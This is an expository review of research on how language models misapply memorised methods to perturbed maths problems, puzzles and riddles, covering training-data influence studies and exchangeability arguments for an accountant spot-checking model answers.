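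*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as irrelevant material becomes more similar to the question, reasoning models become less accurate and write more before answering, apparently because they mistake the material for useful content. An accountant's files are full of this kind of material, such as last year's figures in the column next to this year's.

### Competition problems with one condition changed

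Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. How likely is it that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of those trios are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the version that Huang and colleagues wrote for *MATH-Perturb*, the three people present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible seatings. The second presenter has to sit between the other two. That person can take any of the ten seats, and the neighbours can be arranged in two ways, so the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

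Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit consecutively and answered 1/12. That premise is true, but three people sitting consecutively can be in six orders, and only two of those put the required person in the middle. The model treated the new condition as the old one and used the old method. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

The benchmark has 279 of these hard perturbations. o1-mini's accuracy fell from 94.3% on the original problems to 78.5% on the perturbed ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 67.0% to 39.4%. Across all 18 models, accuracy dropped by about 20 points on average, compared with 2.5 points when the same people changed only the numbers.

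Much of that difference could be due to difficulty alone, since the edited problems also require deeper mathematics. Huang and colleagues raised the degrees of polynomials, made numbers too large for brute force, and broke the symmetries that had kept the originals manageable.

To separate lack of skill from misapplied methods, the researchers read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 8 of o1-mini's errors (40%) and 5 of Claude's (25%) to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer fitted. The rest were ordinary failures such as algebra slips, missed cases and gaps in knowledge. With such a small sample, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If it is 40%, memorised methods account for roughly half of o1-mini's 16-point drop.

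The models hardly ever recited text. For 15 of the 18, fewer than a tenth of the errors on hard perturbations gave the original problem's answer. Training on the original problem also made little difference. The average drop was 21 points on problems from the part of MATH that developers are meant to train on and 18 points on those from the test part. If the models were mainly recalling particular problems, the gap should be much larger. They carried over something more general, such as a technique or an assumption about what the answer should include. For example, one original problem is to find all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited version is to find only the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini found the right answer, 10, but gave "10 and 13" as its final answer.

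A worked example can make a model more likely to apply a method that no longer fits. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, large proprietary models solved many hard perturbations they had previously failed, but also failed many they had previously solved. For most models the net improvement was under 5%. Worked examples helped GPT-4 a great deal with base-nine addition, but those examples followed the same rule as the questions. An accountant who gives a model last year's calculation as a pattern for this year's risks an error if a condition has changed.

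### Famous puzzles made trivial

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, which is possible only if the difference between them starts as a multiple of three. Here the three differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none is a multiple of three.

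If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all 47 chameleons end up maroon. The edit changes only one number, and the new problem is almost trivial to solve.

This is one of 97 "unpuzzles" by Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They took well-known puzzles from the internet and changed them as little as they could while making the answer obvious. This avoids the problem with *MATH-Perturb*, because a model can't fail the edited puzzles for lack of advanced mathematics. Yet all ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8% and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

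Four people read the answers of eight models and looked for content that belonged to the original puzzle. In 22 of its 97 answers, o1 gave a wrong solution that almost exactly matched the original puzzle's, and in another 10 wrong answers it used some assumption or step from the original. These account for 32 of its 39 errors. The proportion is similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30 of 36) and GPT-4o (63 of 78). These proportions are at least twice those Huang and colleagues found for o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes sense because there is little else to get wrong on a trivial problem, and because Malek and colleagues also counted superfluous recalled steps, which may not have caused the error.

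Right answers could also contain recalled material. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes" but used the argument about multiples of three. It found that the usual obstacle was absent and concluded that the chameleons could all become one colour. That doesn't follow, because there could be other obstacles. The working shows that o1 missed how easy the question was.

Malek and colleagues then retold 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings to test whether the models could handle the easy logic when it didn't resemble a famous puzzle. One replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, so everyone can end up supporting Chelsea.

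| Model | Original puzzle (%) | Trivial version (%) | Trivial version retold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models in this test did better on the retold versions, by 5 to 19 points. Since the logic is the same in both versions, the gain estimates how much resemblance to a famous puzzle lowers scores. For o3 the gain is about three problems out of 64, which could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain a gain in all nine models.

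The resemblance doesn't fully explain the models' errors. Five of the six models in the table still scored lower on a retold trivial problem than on the original puzzle, and none came near 100%, even though the answers are supposed to be obvious. Some may be less obvious than Malek and colleagues intended. Models may also recognise a puzzle by its structure, which the version about football fans who convert in pairs doesn't disguise very well. The retold versions, which o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted and the researchers checked and edited, could also be worded more clearly than the old ones.

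### Whether models assume a typing error

A model might have a good reason to answer the famous puzzle instead of the one in the prompt. If someone types a well-known problem with one odd detail, the detail may well be a mistake, and a helpful assistant might answer the question the person meant to ask.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with RoR-Bench, a collection in Chinese that includes 158 pairs of text problems, mostly at elementary-school level. In one pair, two cars set off from cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h. In the original, they drive towards each other and meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the modified version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Each modified problem had to require a different method of solution, keep the wording as close as possible to the original and avoid ambiguity.

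o1's score fell from 86.1% on the original problems to 29.9% on the modified ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Yan and colleagues then added an instruction in which they guaranteed that the problems were correct and told the models to follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.3%. If the instruction worked as intended, correcting what looked like typing errors accounts for about a fifth of o1's drop and very little of DeepSeek-R1's.

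The instruction also lowered accuracy on the original problems, from 81.9% to 44.4% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and by smaller amounts for other models. Some answers became pedantic. On a problem about whether a game was fair, for example, a model might raise doubts about the definition of fairness and give no verdict.

The models did worst on problems with no solution. RoR-Bench has 32 of these among its text problems, including one about finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. Initially, o1 got 13.8% of them right and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. With the instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem, o1 reached 41.3% and GPT-4.5 rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11.3%. So some models can recognise an unsolvable problem fairly often once told that such problems occur. An accountant whose files sometimes lack a necessary figure may therefore get better results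 by saying so in the prompt.

GPT-4o graded all of these answers, and some of the questions are trick questions that people might also get wrong. Neither fact can fully account for a drop of more than 50 points, but the exact scores are less certain than they appear.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a changed condition, but also more room to carry out the wrong method. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that overrode the simple conditions of a card-guessing problem and instead solved a familiar, more complicated problem with two cards.

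RoR-Bench offers a fairly clean comparison, because Yan and colleagues ran two models both with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Originals, without (%) | Originals, with (%) | Modified, without (%) | Modified, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7 | 81.9 | 21.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 80.0 | 26.8 | 25.1 |

Extended reasoning helped with the original problems but made almost no difference on the modified ones. At least in these two models, it seems to have helped them carry out a method without making them more likely to detect when the method didn't fit.

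In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the unmodified puzzles. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. GPT-4o failed 48 variants that o3 solved, and solved only 3 that o3 failed. But o3 differs from GPT-4o in more than the length of its reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as well as the one in RoR-Bench.

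It's also less clear what the *PHANTOM RECALL* variants test. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say they kept each puzzle's reasoning structure and changed its answer, which would make the variants simple perturbations. But they also say they made the questions as trivial as possible, which would usually mean that the original reasoning no longer applies.

Some variants are also strange. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. In the familiar riddle the river is frozen, but here the day is hot, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A solver who rejects that answer hasn't necessarily failed to reason. The variants also come from only 25 puzzles, so a few puzzles with doubtful answers could affect many of the 149 results. Malek and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their retold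 versions keep the original logic and change only how closely the text resembles the original.

### Models from 2026

In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon then says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is his mother. Calling the surgeon a woman in the text would remove the puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares how models do on riddles with a trick and on versions without one.

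| Model | With the trick (%) | Without the trick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 46.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |

All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro often kept looking for an inventive answer when the plain one was right. The gap between the two newest models on the versions without a trick is far too large to be chance. The 95% interval is 19.5% to 43.3% for Opus 4.6 and 84.8% to 94.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

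Opus 4.6 is also one of the models that lost almost nothing on the audited irrelevant clauses. So a model that is very good at ignoring a useless sentence in a school problem can still be very bad at noticing that a riddle has no trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score suggests that this weakness is avoidable and that a developer can reduce it a great deal within one generation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 48.3%. It would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a new model has made the same improvement.

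Familiar problems in probability can mislead newer models in the same way. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two-thirds of the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which the contestant should stay with the first door, and several models still answered "switch". The study also disguised other classic paradoxes without changing their probabilities, and many models did worse on the disguised versions.

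These results don't show how a model reached a correct answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines this by asking models whether someone who needs their car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Walking is usually sensible for such a short trip, but the car has to be there. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B consistently preferred driving.

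The researchers then varied the distance. For a trip to a coffee shop, a model should favour walking when the shop is near and driving when it is far. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a graph of the model's preference against distance should be flat. In all seven models, the car wash graph had the same S-shape as the coffee shop graph, but shifted towards driving. The need to bring the car counted as one consideration to weigh against a short walk, when it should have ruled out walking at any distance.

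This was true of GPT-OSS-120B as well. It gave the right answer because the need for the car happened to outweigh the distance, and a different distance or a stronger reason to walk might change the answer. The accountant could meet the same problem with a tax relief that is unavailable to companies above a certain size. If the model treats size as one reason among several for refusing the relief, it may correctly refuse it in the cases she checks but grant it in another where everything else looks favourable. Reading the working may not help if the model states the condition but doesn't treat it as decisive.

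Many medical procedures suit most patients with a given set of symptoms but are dangerous for a few. *MedEinst* (2026) tests models on cases altered to include a subtle piece of evidence against the familiar diagnosis. It is named after the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when it is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, significantly more often than some less capable models. The researchers found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to this error. They list GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that are highly accurate on ordinary cases but also highly susceptible to the error.

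People make such mistakes too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday causal problems so that the right answer changed, and found that people and models failed in similar ways. People who got a question wrong the first time were 3.84 times as likely to get it wrong when they saw it again, so inattention doesn't fully explain their errors. The models' errors were also consistent, even between different models on individual questions. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because two models that have learned the same pattern may give the same wrong answer.

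A random check may not catch these errors either. Suppose 20 of the accountant's 1,000 questions look ordinary but contain a condition that rules out the usual method, and the model gets all 20 wrong. If she checks 50 answers at random, she will miss all 20 errors about 35% of the time. She could find many more by searching the questions for unusual conditions, such as an asset that can't be depreciated or a client above the size limit, and checking those answers separately.

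## Tracing derived answers to the training data

In perturbation studies, researchers infer what a model has learned from its behavior. If accuracy falls when the numbers or rules change, the original version was probably more familiar to the model. Researchers usually can't confirm this, because most developers keep their training data private. Some have therefore studied models whose training data they can search, or trained small models on data they chose. An accountant using a commercial model can't do either, but the results suggest which of the answers she hasn't checked depend on the same training as the ones she has.

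### Common numbers and familiar steps

The early studies counted how often terms appeared in the training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on a public 800-gigabyte text collection. They counted each number in that text and asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" Its accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between questions with 24 as the first number and those with 23, although the method of multiplication is the same.

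They then compared accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 77.6 percentage points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the text.

Part of that gap may exist because the more common numbers are easier to multiply. The first number was always below 100, and the most common numbers in that range tend to be small or round. GPT-J also had to give each product without written steps, so the test is closer to reciting a times table than to deriving an answer. The gap almost disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

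In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the steps of a calculation, rather than its numbers, appeared in the training data. To work out 7 × 49, a pupil multiplies 7 by 9, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6. The first step, 7 × 9, also occurs in 7 × 29. The researchers gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems and searched those problems for the partial calculations in its later answers. Partial calculations behind right answers appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong answers, and a second type of problem gave the same result.

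Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model was matching patterns it had seen. But their evidence is only a correlation, and the method may have produced some of it. Their formal definition takes the partial calculations from the model's own working. A wrong step such as 7 × 9 = 64 can't match anything in correct training data, so wrong answers would score lower even if familiarity made no difference.

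They also found that when GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its extra training, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the working. Checking only the final answers would miss these errors.

### Common procedures

A familiar number can appear in an unfamiliar procedure, and vice versa. To test the effect of the procedure's familiarity, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 pairs of tasks that are about equally complex but differ in how often they appear on the internet. They estimated most of the frequencies from public collections of text because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's training data.

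One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with any of the remaining shifts.

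| Task | Common version | GPT-4 (%) | Rare version | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33 | (7/5)x + 31 | 0 |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76 | From second letters | 3 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse order | 32 |

The formula in the common version converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The values of x were the same for both formulas, so their frequency can't explain the difference. McCoy and colleagues also ran a version in which the correct answers were the same for both, and GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one. Sorting numbers is a useful control because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on the two orders.

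How often a shift appears in text doesn't fully predict how well GPT-4 handles it. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the text the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers asked GPT-4 only for the answer, not for step-by-step work, so these scores underestimate what it could do.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. It correctly counted 30 letters in one list but answered 30 for a list of 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29. A model that gets typical results right may therefore still get a surprising one wrong.

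A year later, the same team repeated some of these tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the difference between common and rare versions had disappeared. For acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

The difference returned when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the words alphabetically than in reverse. With less likely messages, it decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. So a model can score equally on two procedures and still do worse at one of them on harder instances.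 Current models are several generations newer than o1, and one that can run code should decode any shift cipher easily.

### How influence functions work

Counting can't establish that a document helped to produce an answer. To test that, a researcher could delete the document, retrain the model and check whether the answer became less likely. Repeating this for millions of documents would take an impractical amount of computation, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function.

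Take a web page of discount exercises and a model's written solution to the problem about the 80-pound coat. The researcher calculates how the model's parameters would shift if the page had counted for slightly more in training, and then how that shift would change the probability of the solution. In symbols,

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and L(x, θ) is the model's error in predicting the text of page x. The gradient ∇L shows how that error changes with each parameter. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameter shift smaller in directions where moving the parameters would quickly raise that error. f is the logarithm of the solution's probability, and ∇f shows how it changes with each parameter.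 A positive influence means that the page made the solution more likely.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would contain about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Documents that demonstrate a method

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. For every question, the researchers scored 5 million documents sampled from the training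 data.

A document that helps a model with one slope problem should help with the others if the model has learned a procedure, but not if it remembers each answer separately. The researchers tested this by correlating the 5 million scores for one question with those for another.

Two models each answered two types of reasoning problem. In three of these four cases, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Neither did most control questions that resembled the reasoning problems but needed no reasoning, so similar wording doesn't explain the result. But some of the correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

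Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

This comparison would be unfair if the sampled documents didn't contain the answers to the reasoning questions. The researchers searched part of the sample and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, in documents ranked outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps. The absence of answers from the top documents is therefore good evidence against recall for the sums, but much weaker evidence against it for the slopes and equations.

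For the slope questions, the top 100 documents usually included code or formulas for calculating a slope. The researchers found these for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One example was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line, which computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected from their share of the data.

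These results are limited because the sample covers only part of the training data, and the most influential documents may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might then depend on a few rare documents, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the attention layers and the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. Their scores measure the probability of a piece of text, whether or not it is correct. In a separate test, though, deleting influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than deleting random ones did.

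The choice of problems is a bigger limitation for an accountant. Ruis and colleagues used only types of problem that a model already got right at least 80% of the time, and all three procedures take a few lines. A model might depend on its training data differently for a procedure it handles badly.

The influence scores for different types of reasoning problem were mostly uncorrelated. A model's success with slopes may therefore be weak evidence of its success with equations, although two procedures could be equally reliable without depending on the same documents. Some skills do carry over between tasks. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained tiny models on meaningless exercises such as matching nested brackets. After further training, these models could be much better at finding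 an item in a long list than models that had not done the exercises.

### Models that start from nothing

Researchers who train a model from scratch know what is new to it. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied templates with blanks for symbols. One template is a short program that sets one variable to 1 and another to −1, then prints one of them. The variable names don't affect the result, so a model that has learned the template should handle names it has never seen.

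They proved that fully connected networks, an older design, don't learn this however much data they get. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, do learn it if the examples are numerous and varied enough. With probability close to 1 − δ,

error ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest chance that any one symbol fills a blank in a template. If the most common name appears in one example in 100, ρ is 100. Making the most common name a hundred times rarer cuts the second term to a tenth of its size. Adding more examples with the same few names doesn't change that term.

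The proof covers a simplified transformer in which only the last layer learns. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that large transformers fail at a seemingly easier task, copying a symbol that never appeared in training, unless the designer adds a small component. This failure should rarely affect commercial models because they build unfamiliar names from familiar pieces.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a larger change than a new name. They tested new sequences of steps using iGSM, a program that generates grade-school math problems. A typical problem states in scrambled order how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, adds some irrelevant facts, and asks how many organs a marsh contains. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers wrap around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

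The researchers divided the problems into training and test sets by solution pattern, meaning the order and type of the steps without the names and numbers. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion patterns, and no pattern appeared in both sets. A model the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, still solved 99% of new problems. It also solved many problems longer than any in its training, so it had learned to combine familiar steps in new ways.

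In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result. They used two operations on strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). A model trained on three of the four possible two-step sequences of these operations got 0.01% of problems right on the fourth. It wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

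The most likely reason the results conflict is that the training data differed in variety. Ye and colleagues drew their training problems from billions of patterns, too many for a small model to memorise, while Zhao and colleagues used three combinations, which any model can memorise. Zhao and colleagues also found that their models quickly learned a missing combination when it made up about 0.015% of the examples in further training. Both results fit the role of diversity in Boix-Adserà's proof, although the proof concerns new symbols rather than new combinations of steps.

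A small amount of exposure also mattered in Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied how many very short problems the models saw in another setting, such as teachers in a school. They then trained the models further on both settings with reinforcement learning. The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting if it made up 0% or 0.1% of the initial training data, but at 1% they could solve even its longest problems.

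Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was right. This measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, but an accountant usually gets one answer and needs it to be right. Still, the result suggests that a model that does a calculation well elsewhere may fail to apply it for a client in an obscure industry that its training data hardly mention.

### Right answers with wrong working

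In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained models on iGSM again, using problems with at most 15 operations. A program checked every step of the models' working.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers with invalid working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 |

Some of the invalid working was easy to spot because the checking program couldn't parse it. But at 23 operations, about half of the invalid working had correct arithmetic and defined every quantity before using it. The program could detect the mistake in these cases only by comparing the working with the problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantity.

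Wrong steps can lead to right answers more easily in iGSM than in ordinary accounts. iGSM has only 23 possible values, so two quantities often match by chance, and multiplying by zero wipes out earlier mistakes. The 31.6% is therefore probably too high for other kinds of problem. But because of the trend, an accountant who checks by reading the working still has to compare each figure with the client's documents as well as check the sums, especially when a calculation is longer than usual.

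Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on working from unrelated problems. These models wrote irrelevant steps but still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. Models that wrote no working scored 88%, so the models could solve most short problems without written steps. But on problems with 15 operations, both kinds of model scored 25% or less, compared with 98.8% with proper working. The models needed written steps for long calculations, even though those steps weren't always a valid derivation of the answer.

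### Agreement and conflict with the perturbation studies

The two kinds of evidence agree best about procedures. GPT-4 did better in base eight than in base nine, and better with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues regard the results of Wu and colleagues on unusual rules as a special case of their own. The influence scores also fit the small drops that newer models show on GSM-Symbolic, since changing the numbers shouldn't matter much if all the instances of a procedure depend on the same documents.

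The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much seeing a particular problem in training matters. Ruis and colleagues almost never found the answer to a reasoning question among the influential documents. Yet in *MATH-Perturb*, changing the numbers lowered models' scores by about 4 points more on problems meant for training than on the others, which suggests that the models partly remembered the originals. These findings can both be true, because thousands of web pages explain how to find a slope, but only a few may explain the trick behind a given competition problem. A model then has less chance to learn the trick separately from that problem. Influence scores for competition problems would test this explanation.

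The problem about Alice's brother is harder to reconcile with these results. Neither the frequency of the numbers nor the frequency of the procedure readily explains why GPT-4's accuracy varied so much between versions with different small numbers. Ruis and colleagues would probably have excluded such a problem, because they kept only problem types that a model solved reliably.

Training data may also explain why models apply methods that don't fit. The documents that Ruis and colleagues found show how to calculate a slope, but documents like these are unlikely to discuss problems where the calculation would be a mistake. The cause is easier to see in iGSM, where every training problem asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues asked for an earlier quantity instead, the model sometimes continued towards the end of the chain. In problems with many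 irrelevant facts, the share of correct answers that contained unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and most of those steps belonged to the old chain. They were harmless because the model still reported the right quantity. A similar habit would cause errors in accounting if a model that had always depreciated whole properties depreciated the land along with the building.

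## The level at which checked answers can stand for unchecked ones

If the accountant draws her 50 checks at random from all 1,000 answers, she can estimate the overall error rate without knowing anything about procedures. But if some answers take too long to check, or some questions haven't come in yet, she has to argue from the answers she could check to the ones she couldn't. She might argue from some loan calculations to others, or from loans and discounts to leases. The argument about leases needs much more evidence, and the mathematics of exchangeability shows why.

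### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose the accountant thinks that the order of her answers is irrelevant, and that she could go on asking questions of the same kind indefinitely. De Finetti proved that her probabilities must then take a particular form. If k of n answers are right, the probability of getting them in any given order is

P = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

Here θ is the long-run share of right answers, and π describes how likely she thinks each value of θ is. She must reason as if the model had a fixed but unknown success rate, and as if each answer were independently right with that probability. In the simple case of the model that either has a procedure and gets 90% right, or lacks it and gets 10% right, π gives each rate a probability of one half. A checked answer is useful because it helps her learn which rate is the true one.

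Conversely, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable, so being unsure of the success rate doesn't break exchangeability.

The assumption that the questions could go on indefinitely matters. Two slips of paper, one marked "right" and one "wrong", are exchangeable if their order is random, but no unknown success rate can describe them. With an unknown success rate, a right answer never makes the next one less likely to be right, whereas here a right answer on the first slip guarantees a wrong one on the second.

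Exchangeability describes what a person knows, not how the outcomes came about. Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain this in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* with an urn of coloured balls. The mix of colours is fixed rather than random, but the person drawing the balls doesn't know it. The accountant can therefore lose exchangeability by learning something, even if the model stays the same. If she finds out that the questions she checked came from a published textbook and the others didn't, she can no longer treat the two groups as interchangeable.

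### Procedures that differ in reliability

De Finetti's example of partial exchangeability, which Fortini and Petrone quote, is tossing two coins. If the coins look identical, a person may treat all the tosses as one exchangeable sequence. If they are completely different, the tosses of one give no information about the other. If they are almost alike, the tosses of one still affect what the person expects of the other, but less directly.

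His theorem extends to this case. Each coin, or each procedure, has its own long-run rate, and π becomes a joint distribution over all the rates. What the accountant can learn about leases from loans depends entirely on how she thinks the two rates are related.

A two-level model is the simplest way to relate them. Each procedure's reliability is drawn at random from a population of reliabilities, and each answer is then correct with that probability. Suppose the population follows a Beta(1.8, 0.2) distribution. The two numbers work like earlier counts of right and wrong answers, so the average reliability is 1.8/2 = 0.90. Reliability varies a lot around that average, with about 46% of procedures above 99%, 27% below 90% and 5% below 50%.

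If the accountant checks n answers from one procedure and k are right, the chance that the next answer from that procedure is right is (1.8 + k)/(2 + n).

| Checks on one procedure | Forecast for its next instance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8/2 = 0.900 |
| One, right | 2.8/3 = 0.933 |
| One, wrong | 1.8/3 = 0.600 |
| Twenty, all right | 21.8/22 = 0.991 |
| Twenty, one wrong | 20.8/22 = 0.945 |

None of these results changes the 0.90 forecast for a new procedure from the same population. Twenty right answers about loans show that the model's loan procedure is probably reliable, but they don't make its lease procedure any more likely to be reliable. Runs like this are common, since a procedure drawn at random from this population would pass twenty checks 58% of the time.

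The forecast for a new procedure does not change because the example treats the population as known. In practice, the accountant has to learn about the population too. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to follow a Beta(1.8, 0.2) distribution, with an average of 0.90, or a Beta(1.2, 0.8) distribution, with an average of 0.60. Her forecast for any procedure is then 0.75. Twenty right answers about loans raise her forecast for leases to 0.86, because that result is about six times as likely in the population with the higher average. One right answer on each of twenty different procedures would raise it to 0.90, the highest it can go, and leave almost no doubt about which population is the right one.

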